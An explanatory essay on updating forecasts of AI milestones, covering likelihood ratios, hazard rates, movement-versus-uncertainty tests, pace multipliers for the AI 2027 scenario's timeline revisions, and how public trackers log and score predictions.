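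A tracker who refuses to state a likelihood ratio still uses one, since any change from 30% to another probability implies it. Stating the inputs shows other people where they disagree. A sceptic might accept the 30% and the 60% but think that the report had a 40% chance of appearing even if the claim is false. That gives a ratio of 1.5 and a new probability of 39%, against the tracker's 63%. They disagree only about how often a weaker system completes the exercise, which nobody could tell from the two final probabilities alone. An evaluator could investigate that by running some older models.

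The objection is right about precision, though, so the tracker should publish the range as well as the central figure, and shouldn't defend 63% against someone who says 58%.

### When nothing happens

A month without the event can also be evidence. The hazard of an event is the chance that it happens in a given month if it hasn't happened yet. If the hazard is constant and the event has a 40% chance of happening within 24 months, the monthly hazard is about 2.1%. The chance of 24 months passing without the event is 60%, so the chance of 12 months passing without it is the square root of 0.6, or about 77%. If the event hasn't happened after a year, the chance that it happens within the original 24 months has therefore fallen from 40% to about 23%.

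Bayes' rule gives the same answer. If the event happens within 24 months, there is a 44% chance that it happens in the second year. If it doesn't happen within 24 months, a quiet first year is certain. The likelihood ratio for a quiet first year is therefore 0.44, which lowers the odds from 0.67 to 0.29.

A constant hazard suits events that could happen at any time, but AI systems keep improving, so the hazard of an AI milestone may rise. In each row below, the event starts with a 40% chance of happening within 24 months.

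| Hazard over the 24 months | Chance left after 12 quiet months |
|---|---|
| Halves every 12 months | 16% |
| Constant | 23% |
| Rises steadily from zero | 32% |
| Doubles every four months | 36% |
| Zero for the first 12 months, because no suitable test will run before then | 40% |

A rising hazard delays the fall in probability but doesn't prevent it. If the hazard doubles every four months, the chance of reaching the milestone by the deadline is still about 23% after 20 months without it, then falls to zero over the last four if it still hasn't arrived. With a constant hazard, the chance would be 8% at month 20. A tracker should choose the shape of the hazard at the start, because otherwise anyone who wants to keep a forecast high can claim later that most of the probability was near the end.

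Silence is also weaker evidence if the event could happen without the tracker hearing about it, for instance because an AI company keeps a successful model private. If only half of such events become public and the hazard is constant, 12 months without news lowers the probability from 40% to 32% instead of 23%. That 32% includes a 13% chance that the event has already happened.

A milestone that misses its predicted date may still arrive later, and how much the miss lowers the probability that it ever arrives depends on why the tracker was unsure. If the hazard rate is known and constant, the miss doesn't lower that probability at all. An event that started with a 40% chance of happening within 24 months still has a 40% chance of happening in the next 24, however many months have passed without it, and it will almost certainly happen eventually.

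The result is different if the tracker doubts that the event is possible. Suppose there is a 50% chance that current methods can ever beat a well-defended network and, if they can, an 80% chance that they will do so within 24 months, with a constant hazard. The overall chance within 24 months is again 40%. If the event doesn't happen in the first year, that chance falls to 17%, and the chance that current methods can ever do it falls from 50% to 31%. If it doesn't happen in the second year either, the forecast has failed, but there is still a 17% chance that current methods can do it.

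### Why a forecaster can't expect to move in a known direction

A forecaster's present probability has to equal the average of their possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is, so someone who expects to be at 70% next month should be at 70% now. The invented forecast for the live-network milestone, which would move from 40% to either 70% or 20%, follows this rule, since 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%. By the same rule, if Eve would go from 3% to 6% after a serious breach, which she considers 15% likely, she has to fall to about 2.5% if no such breach occurs.

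The rule applies to the average revision, so a revision in one direction can be much more likely than one in the other. If a milestone has a 40% chance of being reached by a deadline 24 months away, and the hazard is constant, there is a 98% chance that it won't be reached in the next month, which would lower the probability slightly, to 38.7%. There is a 2% chance that it will be reached, which would raise the probability to 100%. Twelve small downward revisions in a row may therefore be rational.

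*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives the example of a politician who wins an election if he avoids a gaffe in every remaining period, with the same chance of a gaffe in each. With three periods left, his chance of winning is 12.5%, and it rises to 25%, 50% and 100% if he makes no mistakes. (The paper's table gives the chance of a gaffe as a quarter, but its numbers fit a half.) An observer who saw only the campaigns without gaffes would think the forecaster had been too pessimistic every time, but across all campaigns the politician loses seven out of eight, as the initial 12.5% implies.

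A forecaster who errs in the same direction on many different questions has a problem. Cotra titled one of her 2026 posts *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. A forecaster with that record should check whether their current forecasts are also too low and, if so, raise them without waiting for the next surprise.

Slow updating also makes the direction of later changes predictable. If a result justifies a move from 40% to 70% but the tracker publishes 45%, 50%, then 55% over six months, readers can guess the next figure after the first few. Christiano (2018) argues that people have an incentive to do this when others judge them by how often they change their minds, since a large correction looks like an admission of error. A tracker's record may therefore look steady because of this incentive, so steadiness alone is a weak reason to praise it.

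### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin also provide a way to test whether a forecaster's probability moves too much or too little without knowing the evidence. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability, so it is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If a forecaster follows Bayes' rule, the expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Repeated large revisions should therefore, on average, leave the forecaster more certain.

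The proof is short. When a probability changes from p to q, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

A rational forecaster's next probability q equals the current probability p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero, whether for one change or the sum of many.

An invented record for the defended simulation shows the calculation.

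| Month | Probability | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | 30% | – | 0.2100 |
| November | 50% | 0.0400 | 0.2500 |
| December | 40% | 0.0100 | 0.2400 |
| January | 60% | 0.0400 | 0.2400 |
| February | 75% | 0.0225 | 0.1875 |

The total movement is 0.1125, while uncertainty has fallen by only 0.0225, so the tracker has moved five times as much as expected. But if a system passes in March, the last step to 100% adds 0.0625 to the movement, and uncertainty falls to zero. The movement is then 0.175 and the reduction 0.21, a ratio of 0.83. If the deadline passes without a success, the ratio is 3.2. The same five forecasts could therefore make the tracker seem slightly too cautious or far too excitable, depending on an event that hadn't happened when the tracker made them.

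Chance has this much influence even when the forecaster is known to be rational. In another of Augenblick and Rabin's examples, an observer watches two tosses of a fair coin and tracks the probability of two heads. The movement is 1/16 if the first toss is tails and 5/16 if it is heads, regardless of the second toss. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, but no single pair of tosses produces that amount.

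Extreme swings in a single series can still count against a forecaster. Augenblick and Rabin show that someone who starts at 50% and updates rationally until the question resolves has less than a 5% chance of a total movement (the sum of squared changes) above about 2.07, and they believe the true limit is closer to 1.31. Even reaching 1.31 takes about 21 changes of 25 percentage points each. There is no similar lower limit, because a rational forecaster may barely move during a long series of quiet months.

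They recommend using their main test only when the total movement across all the series is at least 3. A prediction that starts at 50% has an expected movement of 0.25 by the time it resolves, so a tracker would need about 12 of them. One that starts at 10% has an expected movement of 0.09, so the tracker would need about 33. AI predictions also tend to move together, since one strong model can raise half the probabilities on a page in a week. Twelve of them therefore provide less information than twelve unrelated predictions.

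A forecaster who ignores every result until the question resolves will still pass the test on average, provided the starting probabilities were right. The formula also can't detect errors in updates that start at exactly 50%, because 2p − 1 is then zero. Rounding can also make a rational forecaster appear to move too much. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, rounding to the nearest 10% made the apparent movement 9% too large, while rounding to the nearest 5% had almost no effect.

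### How people revise their forecasts

Tetlock's experts usually revised their probabilities too little after a surprise. He compared their revisions with those Bayes' rule prescribed, given the odds they had placed on the possible outcomes. According to Collins, "foxes", who draw on many different ideas, made about 59% of the prescribed change. "Hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, made 19% of it, and in some exercises they moved in the wrong direction. If Bayes' rule prescribed a fall from 70% to 40%, a typical fox would have stopped at about 52% and a typical hedgehog at about 64%.

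*Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes two of the defences that forecasters use when events go against their predictions. They claim that the predicted outcome almost happened, or that it will happen eventually. Both claims are easier to make when the original prediction was vague.

Both defences can be reasonable. If a system completes a defended range in four attempts out of ten and the pass mark is five, that is some evidence that a pass is near. But a forecaster who wants credit for four successes has to accept that five would have been only a narrow pass. The timing defence is reasonable if the hazard rate is well known, as with the event that always has a 40% chance of happening in the next 24 months. It is much weaker if nobody knows whether the event is possible, because two years without it then cut the chance that it ever happens from 50% to 17%. A forecaster who claims to have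 been wrong only about the date should say how much that chance has fallen.

In a much larger study, *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) found that accurate forecasters make small, frequent changes to their forecasts. They analysed forecasts by 515 volunteers in a four-year tournament for a US intelligence research agency, covering 481 geopolitical questions that typically stayed open for about three months. To avoid finding patterns by chance, they measured each person's updating habits on one half of the questions and accuracy on the other.

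The average volunteer made two forecasts per question, including the first, and changed the probability by 20 percentage points at a time. Superforecasters, an elite group, made about five forecasts per question and changed the probability by 11 points at a time. People who made small, frequent updates had an average Brier score of 0.29, while those who made large, infrequent updates averaged 0.43. The Brier score measures forecasting error, so lower is better.

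Small updates mostly went with accurate first forecasts, which needed little correction, so it would be a mistake to conclude that a tracker should simply make smaller updates. Frequent updating was unrelated to the accuracy of first forecasts but was the best predictor of the accuracy of final ones. Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each update had been smaller or larger. Shrinking the updates increased errors by up to 4%, while enlarging them by 20 to 30% reduced errors by 0.3%. About 65% of the volunteers would have done better with larger updates, and 25% with smaller ones.

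The results of training give some support to the idea that a good starting point matters. The organizers randomly assigned about half of the participants to roughly an hour of training on base rates, combining several sources and updating on new information. The training improved accuracy by 8 to 10%, and trained forecasters made 12% smaller updates than the others, although nobody had told them to. For an AI milestone, this suggests spending more time on the first probability, for example by checking how often similar predictions have come true.

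By another measure, forecasters in the same tournament revised their probabilities too much. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 3,408 people and 291 events from its first three years and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. They thought careless reporting was unlikely to explain this, because the random error would have needed a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points when the forecast was near 50%. The tendency also persisted among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, whose excess movement in the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.71 with their excess movement in the second half.

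The two results are compatible because the recalculation used only each person's last forecast, while the movement test used every revision. People could overreact to minor news partway through a question and still revise too little when decisive news arrived. For someone tracking AI, the minor news would be benchmark records and product announcements, and the decisive news would be something like an independent test against active defenders.

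Geopolitical questions may also be a poor guide to AI. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to fields such as drug trials, where data arrives in a few highly informative steps. Evidence about AI often arrives this way, because a company can release a new model and a dozen test results on the same day. The move from 30% to 63% was three times as large as a superforecaster's average update, but it was correct for a likelihood ratio of 4.

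Research on AI forecasts has mostly studied people who disagree about very distant outcomes. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The "concerned" group, all experts in the field, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave about 0.12%. In a related tournament on existential risks, participants discussed their forecasts for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side changed the other's views much. The organizers suspected that people were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, since nobody would find out for decades who was right. Both sides could also have been rational to keep their views if they already knew the main arguments, because an argument someone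 has already taken into account has a likelihood ratio of 1.

The concerned group's odds were about 200 times the sceptics', so a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach 20%. A result with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise the sceptics only from 0.12% to 0.48%, but it would raise the concerned group from 20% to 50%. The gap between them would grow from about 20 percentage points to almost 50, even though both groups had updated correctly.

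## Revising a date from the pace of progress

Bayes' rule gives a tracker a new probability for a fixed date. When a scenario with a whole schedule, such as *AI 2027*, starts to slip, the tracker also wants new dates for the later milestones. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's 2025 predictions in February 2026, they estimated how fast AI was progressing compared with the scenario, then stretched the rest of the schedule to match.

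### From observed progress to a new date

The grader takes the level that an indicator has reached and looks up when the scenario expected that level. The pace multiplier is

pace = predicted time to reach the level / actual time,

with both times counted from April 2025, when the scenario came out. If the scenario expected a level after six months and it took nine, the pace is 0.67. To get a new date for a later milestone, the grader divides its scheduled time by the pace. The scenario has a superhuman coder, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, in March 2027, which is month 23. At a pace of 0.65, the milestone arrives after 23/0.65 ≈ 35 months, in March 2028.

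The 0.65 figure is AI Futures Project's own overall estimate for the quantitative predictions. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of during 2027. The method therefore delays the start of the takeoff and lengthens it from 12 months to about 18.

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, but the average doesn't include them. In one of the misses, the scenario's leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the graders estimated the real lead at zero to two months.

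### What the 65% is an average of

The overall pace depends on how the grader combines the predictions. The last column below applies each figure to the superhuman coder.

| Method | Pace | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the published averages across categories | 58% | August 2028 |
| Headline estimate | 65% | March 2028 |
| Highest of the published averages across categories | 66% | March 2028 |
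| Mean, with each prediction counting equally | 75% | November 2027 |
| Median, with each prediction counting equally | 84% | July 2027 |

The individual predictions give a faster pace because 7 of the 15 are about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average within categories first. They argue that most of the uncertainty about AI timelines concerns how capable AI will be with a given amount of computing power, and that graders can track capability directly.

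Grouping the compute predictions is probably right, because most of them depend on the same data-centre construction. Counting all seven separately would be like treating several newspaper articles about one test as separate evidence. But averaging by category gives a lot of weight to categories with little data, such as the effect of AI on AI research, which nobody can observe directly. Reasonable graders could choose different weights, so a tracker should publish the 13-month range as well as the central date.

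### Four indicators behind the average

In mid-2025, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 72% to 74.5%, short of the scenario's 85%. If the expected rise was a straight line, the pace was about 0.2 times the predicted one. Faulty test cases may partly explain this, since they may have capped honest scores at about 84%. With such a cap, the measured pace would keep falling however good AI became at programming. Epoch AI, a research institute, doubted that flawed questions had held scores down to about 80%. It cited estimates that only 5 to 10% of the questions were flawed, and found that, between them, models had solved 87% of the problems. OpenAI's later audit makes a cap more plausible, although still above the scores of 2025.

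OpenAI's revenue beat the forecast, but its valuation rose more slowly than predicted. Annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. The valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, whereas the scenario had a company worth that much in June. In whole months from April, that took six instead of the predicted two, a pace of 33%. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, Lifland put the pace at 44%, presumably because he used more exact dates, and a few weeks make a large difference over such short periods. He also said revenue and valuation averaged 80%, which implies about 116% for revenue alone.

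A few months later, he considered valuation roughly on schedule, near the $1 trillion in the scenario for April 2026. A reader disagreed, citing OpenAI's official valuation of $852 billion, while Lifland trusted the prices of privately traded shares more. Valuations jump whenever a company raises money, so neither 44% in February nor 100% in the spring was a good guide to the next year.

R&D uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the software side of AI research, had a pace of only 17%. This looks like a near-standstill, but most of it comes from a change to the starting point. AI Futures Project explained that it had estimated uplift for early 2025 before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. It then lowered that estimate, and its new figure for late 2025 was about the same as its old one for early 2025. Kokotajlo commented that the slope of the line was similar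 to what he had expected, but the whole line was lower. (Lifland described the pace as "17% slower" than predicted, but that would be a pace of 83%, which doesn't fit the calculation.)

The formula fails when the starting estimate was wrong. In an invented example, a forecaster expects uplift to rise from 1.3 to 1.5 in ten months, but it rises from 1.1 to 1.3. Uplift grows by the predicted amount, but at month ten it has only reached the level expected at month zero. The formula therefore gives a pace of 0/10, and dividing by zero postpones every later milestone forever. A more sensible reading is that uplift is ten months behind, so a milestone scheduled for month 23 arrives in month 33. In such cases, a tracker should add a fixed delay instead of stretching the schedule.

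For METR's 80% coding horizon, the corrected curve gives a pace of 1.04 and a superhuman coder in February 2027. The curve the forecasters first published, which contained an error, gives a pace of 0.66 and a date of March 2028. A tracker should use the published curve to grade the forecasters, since it was their public prediction, and the corrected curve to get the best new date, since it shows how their model actually related horizons to the superhuman coder.

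Even the corrected curve depends on that model. On the older model's curve, the 80% horizon reaches about three work weeks by the end of 2026. In the newer AI Futures Model, a trajectory as fast as *AI 2027* has a horizon of about a year by then. A system with a three-week horizon would therefore be on schedule under the older model but far behind under the newer one. METR's tasks are too short to measure either horizon reliably.

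### What the division assumes

Dividing by the pace assumes that AI will keep progressing at the same speed relative to the scenario. A slightly longer formula drops that assumption. Let t be the months that have passed, m the pace so far, n the pace from now on, and T the month in which the scenario has the milestone. Progress so far has covered m × t months of the schedule, so the milestone arrives in month

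t + (T − m × t) / n.

In February 2026, t was 10 and m was about 0.65, so progress had covered 6.5 of the 23 scheduled months and 16.5 remained. If n is also 0.65, the milestone arrives in March 2028, as before. If n falls to 0.5, it arrives in November 2028, and if n rises to 1, it arrives in mid-2027. These dates differ only because of n, which the grading does not measure.

Uncertainty about the pace also makes late dates more likely than the central figure suggests. At a constant pace of 0.75, the milestone takes about 31 months. A pace of 1 would save 8 months, but a pace of 0.5 would add 15.

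Lifland and Kokotajlo expected n to be lower, at least before counting AI's own contribution to research, because they thought training compute and the number of human researchers would grow more slowly. They adjusted for this by setting the AI Futures Model to match the stretched schedule without that slowdown, then adding the slowdown back. This moved the predicted takeoff from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The model leaves out AI's effect on hardware research, which would make the dates earlier.

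At the time, both forecasters' own medians for the full automation of coding were later than the start of the adjusted takeoff. Kokotajlo's was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Kokotajlo also expected the takeoff to last about one year, not two.

The method also assumes that the indicators keep the same relation to the goal. AI could reach the scenario's coding horizons on time and still be poor at choosing experiments, and the takeoff would then not follow on schedule. Lifland wrote in the Second Thoughts comments that everyone agrees AI needs skills beyond coding to automate AI research. The disagreement is over whether AI that has mastered coding will soon acquire the others. Naam objects that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. If he is right, a pace based on benchmark horizons can be accurate and still give much too early a date for automated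 research.

### Revisions in April and August

The group has moved its dates earlier in every update since the grading. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) covered the Automated Coder, a milestone slightly easier than the superhuman coder. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, Kokotajlo's median moved about a year and a half earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by about the same amount.

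In August, AI Futures Project put the overall pace at roughly 70 to 90%. Part of the rise from 65% may reflect a change in the set of predictions rather than faster progress. The group dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the slow SWE-bench result, and the compute predictions for late 2025. Dropping old predictions is reasonable because recent progress is a better guide to the future, but a tracker who does so should also calculate the new pace with the old set to show how much of the change comes from the selection.

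According to the August update, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. Applying the 75% pace to the scenario's March 2027 date for the superhuman coder gives November 2027 instead. The published dates make sense if the scenario reaches the Automated Coder, the easier milestone, around the turn of 2026–27. A tracker who confused the two milestones would therefore be several months off even with the correct pace.

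Kokotajlo gave this method little weight and moved his forecast only one month earlier because of it. He relied mainly on three other methods, which extrapolate time horizons, company revenue and coding uplift. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1, the extra speed, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August 2026, the doubling time at 5 months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and this puts the milestone in May 2028.

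The result depends heavily on guessed inputs. A doubling time of 3.5 months gives November 2027, and a present uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that METR's study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because keen users of AI were less likely to take part. The evidence for fast doubling came from surveys of Anthropic's employees, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the 1.25 is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the 4 is a geometric mean from a later survey, so the change in method may explain some of the increase.

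Kokotajlo became slightly more confident when the three methods gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the parameters for all three. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but they acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced their choices. Their final medians for the Automated Coder were far apart: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead (a co-author of the update), and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so the choice between a pace of 65% and 75% matters little by comparison.

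The August update also clarified that the forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier material had implied that the forecasters allowed for deliberate slowdowns, although some did not. A tracker estimating the actual date has to adjust for this. If a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past then, the overall chance is 0.7 × 60% = 42%.

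### The November revision

The largest change came after METR's review of Anthropic, in which METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the rough doubling in the company's pace. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (METR's measured rate of 1.9 gives the same figure, since 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7.) The scenario reaches this speedup about five months later, so AI had covered 24 months of the scenario's schedule in 19 months, about 1.26 times the scenario's pace. In its February grading, the group had put the pace of R&D uplift, a closely related measure, at 0.17.

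Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, so large a speedup by November had less than a 4% chance. The group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company would choose to keep such an AI over having the world's best human research team, even if that meant dismissing all its human researchers. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

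Their simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model that matched a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026, and the median date in those runs was February 2027. When they required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 as well, the date moved later, because slower growth could explain both figures. One more data point can therefore change the date noticeably.

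The speedup is also uncertain. If the overall acceleration falls within METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's own factor could be anywhere from 1.24 to 2.6. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and there was some disagreement about it within the METR team. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that a sceptic of rapid self-improvement found the report "missing too much" after Anthropic's redactions.

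The relation between the indicator and the milestone may not have held either. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, about a month before AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. If that order were right, Anthropic should already have had such a coder in November 2026. But The Indian Express describes human researchers who remain in control and mostly use AI as an assistant. This suggests that the speedup came earlier, relative to other abilities, than the scenario assumed, though it doesn't rule out a superhuman coder. A tracker who moved every later milestone five months earlier would miss this difference.

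Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also complains that many people updated in November when they should have done so months before, since the AI companies had already described their internal progress. A forecaster who expected METR to confirm those descriptions should have updated in advance. The August model gave that a probability of under 4%, so if the AI Futures Project made a mistake, it was in how it weighed the companies' statements in August.

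### How other forecasters did

The grading of *AI 2027* covers one group and one scenario. A survey by the AI Digest is broader, with 421 people making forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The last column below shows the actual gain divided by the gain the median forecaster expected. This ratio compares scores rather than times, so it is only a rough counterpart of the pace multiplier.

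| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain / expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench (security puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |

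Progress was therefore about as fast as these forecasters expected, or somewhat faster, except on SWE-bench Verified. A tracker who followed only that benchmark would have concluded that AI was behind the forecasts in 2025, whereas Cybench alone would have suggested it was ahead. The comparison isn't exact because the organizers updated some starting scores a few weeks after the survey opened.

The forecasters were not typical of experts in general. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Yet even their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, just over half the actual $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure was outdated, at $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but this explains only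 part of the error. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion.

Epoch's reviewer argues that whether someone should update depends on why they hold their view. People who expect AI to match humans late because they expect slow progress on benchmarks should move their dates earlier if benchmarks rise quickly. Others expect benchmarks to rise quickly but think high scores mean little for real work. The review cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who differs from Lifland on this point and expects AI to take decades to match humans. For someone with Erdil's view, a year of fast benchmark progress has a likelihood ratio near 1, though a surprising year for revenue might move him more.

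The same argument applies to the pace multiplier. A tracker who believes that benchmarks measure progress towards automated research can divide the remaining schedule by a benchmark pace. A tracker who doubts this should use revenue or studies of actual work, which are noisier. The survey gives neither side much support about the benchmarks themselves. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 made more aggressive forecasts than the others, but their forecasts did not score significantly better or worse.

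The survey also shows how wide a tracker's ranges should be. Some participants gave 80% intervals, which should contain the result about 80% of the time. On the five benchmarks, 70 to 87% of the intervals contained it, which is reasonably good, but for revenue only 58% did. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel later made a similar mistake about capability. By May 2026, AI had nearly reached the 80% time horizon the panel had forecast for the end of the year.

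## Keeping the record and reading a scorecard

A tracker keeps a log because nobody can check a year of revisions from memory, not even the person who made them. Each entry records one event and what the tracker concluded from it.

### A sample entry

*AI 2027* predicted that AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025. Suppose a tracker read "mid-2025" as ending on 31 August, marked the prediction Not met, and opened a follow-up with the same wording but a closing date of 31 December. The event in the entry below comes from *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a forum post that graded the scenario after six months. The entry date, the probabilities and the likelihood ratio are invented.

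| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original wording | "we forecast that they score 65% on the OSWorld benchmark of basic computer tasks" |
| Criteria version | 1: the original OSWorld, with any harness, by 31 December 2025 |
| Date of event | 3 October 2025 |
| Date of entry | 6 October 2025 |
| Source | A forum post's report of a score for Agent S3, a harness that the company Simular built around GPT-5 |
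| Evidence for | The system scored 70%, about as well as a skilled person |
| Evidence against | The test was OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version, and the harness used ten runs per task |
| Status before and after | Open, Open |
| Probability before and after | 40%, 57% |
| Reason | Likelihood ratio of 2: the system seems skilled enough, but hardly anyone still runs the original test |
| What would reverse it | Evidence that the new version is much easier, or a score well below 65% for the same system on the original |

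The status here depends on the version of the criteria. A version 2 that accepted OSWorld-Verified would change it to Met, about a month after the scenario's date. The forum post originally made this substitution without mentioning it. After a reader objected, its author acknowledged the difference but argued that the two tests are interchangeable because skilled people score about 70% on both. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 36% on the new version and 28% on the original, while OpenAI's Operator scored 31% and 38%. Two systems are too few to establish how scores on the two tests relate. One commenter estimated that the best score on the original was still only about 56%.

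Exact dates and scores matter because summaries of them can differ widely. *Checking in on AI-2027* concluded that the scenario's predictions were late by weeks, not months. A commenter calculated that growth on SWE-bench Verified was 33% slower than predicted, because the score had risen 12 points in six months instead of 15 in five. Both summaries can be accurate, since a few weeks' delay is a large fraction of a five-month forecast.

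### Why old entries stay

A tracker who finds a mistake should leave the old entry in place and add a new one that corrects it. If the tracker adopts version 2 of the OSWorld criteria, for example, the new entry changes the status to Met and gives the reason. Readers can then see that the tracker wrote the new criteria after the score came out.

Old estimates also help explain why a prediction missed. Without the AI Futures Project's original estimate of R&D uplift, for example, nobody could tell whether its low grade on that prediction came from slow progress or from a wrong starting point.

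*Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* (2025), a question on the betting site Manifold, follows the same practice, with dated clarifications below the original text. One from July 2025 explains how to measure revenue if the leading AI company is a division of a larger one, and another from August defines "late 2026" as the end of the year. People who bet in June can see that the rules were less precise at the time.

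Sources need the same protection, since AI companies sometimes correct their reports and web pages disappear. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) is a daily list of AI news with a quotation and a link to an archived copy for every item. The site keeps this list separate from its verdicts, so it can record an item before deciding what it proves.

A complete log is long and full of outdated figures, so most readers also need a summary page. The tracker can compile this page from the latest entry for each prediction.

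### How existing trackers work

The AI 2027 Tracker has a page for each of its 53 predictions, with the original claim, evidence for and against, the reasoning behind the status, and what would change that status. Each page is close to the sample entry but lacks a probability. AI agents gather the evidence, so the owner can catch misread sources when approving their work, but not sources the agents missed.

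The State of AI Report makes about ten predictions a year, each with a named event, a threshold or a deadline. Of its latest 10 predictions, 2 were hits and 5 were partials. With half credit for partials, its score in July 2026 was 75% on industry and 38% on geopolitics. There were only four geopolitical predictions, so each counts for 25 percentage points. The report attributes its misses mostly to timing. In 2018, for instance, it predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year, which was several years too early.

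Edison (2026), in *Situational Awareness*, graded eight predictions from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay of the same name. Three were On track, one was Wrong, two were Open and two were Pending. Edison set out to state what would change each verdict but gave conditions for only four. Besides the one for open-source AI, they are:

- "AI outpaces college graduates by 2025–26" becomes Wrong if, at the end of 2026, models still can't do most representative entry-level office tasks without someone cleaning up after them.
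- "Scaling continues" becomes Wrong if the next generation of models falls more than a factor of ten below the trend, or if a major AI company publicly gives up on scaling.
- "AGI by 2027" becomes Wrong on 1 January 2028 unless AI has automated a "meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering. Edison asked readers to help define that phrase before the deadline.

The first condition sets a stricter standard than the one behind the current verdict. Edison rated the prediction On track largely because of benchmark scores, including about 83% on a test of office work, but would reverse the verdict based on how much work models can finish unaided. A model could already score well enough on benchmarks to support the current verdict while failing the standard for unaided work. It would be better to use the same standard for both decisions.

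*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) had graded the same essay less than three weeks earlier, using evidence up to 21 May. Dubach counted eight predictions as confirmed and eight as falsified. The falsified ones include a voluntary merger of AI companies and trillions of dollars from Congress. In the essay, both are part of a government AGI project, which Edison left Open because it isn't due until 2027 or 2028. The two scorecards differ on when a prediction has failed and on how many predictions the essay contains.

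### What the percentage is a percentage of

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts a forecast only once it is settled, which makes it stricter than the AI 2027 Tracker. In September 2026 it had settled 5 of its 11 forecasts, and only one of those had come true. Three of the unsettled forecasts were on track but didn't count. The table shows how much such choices affect the headline figure.

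| Scorecard | Counted as success | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 Tracker, April 2026 | Confirmed, Ahead or On Track | All 53 | 51% |
| AI 2027 Tracker, April 2026 | Confirmed, Ahead or On Track | 44, leaving out Not Yet Testable | 61% |
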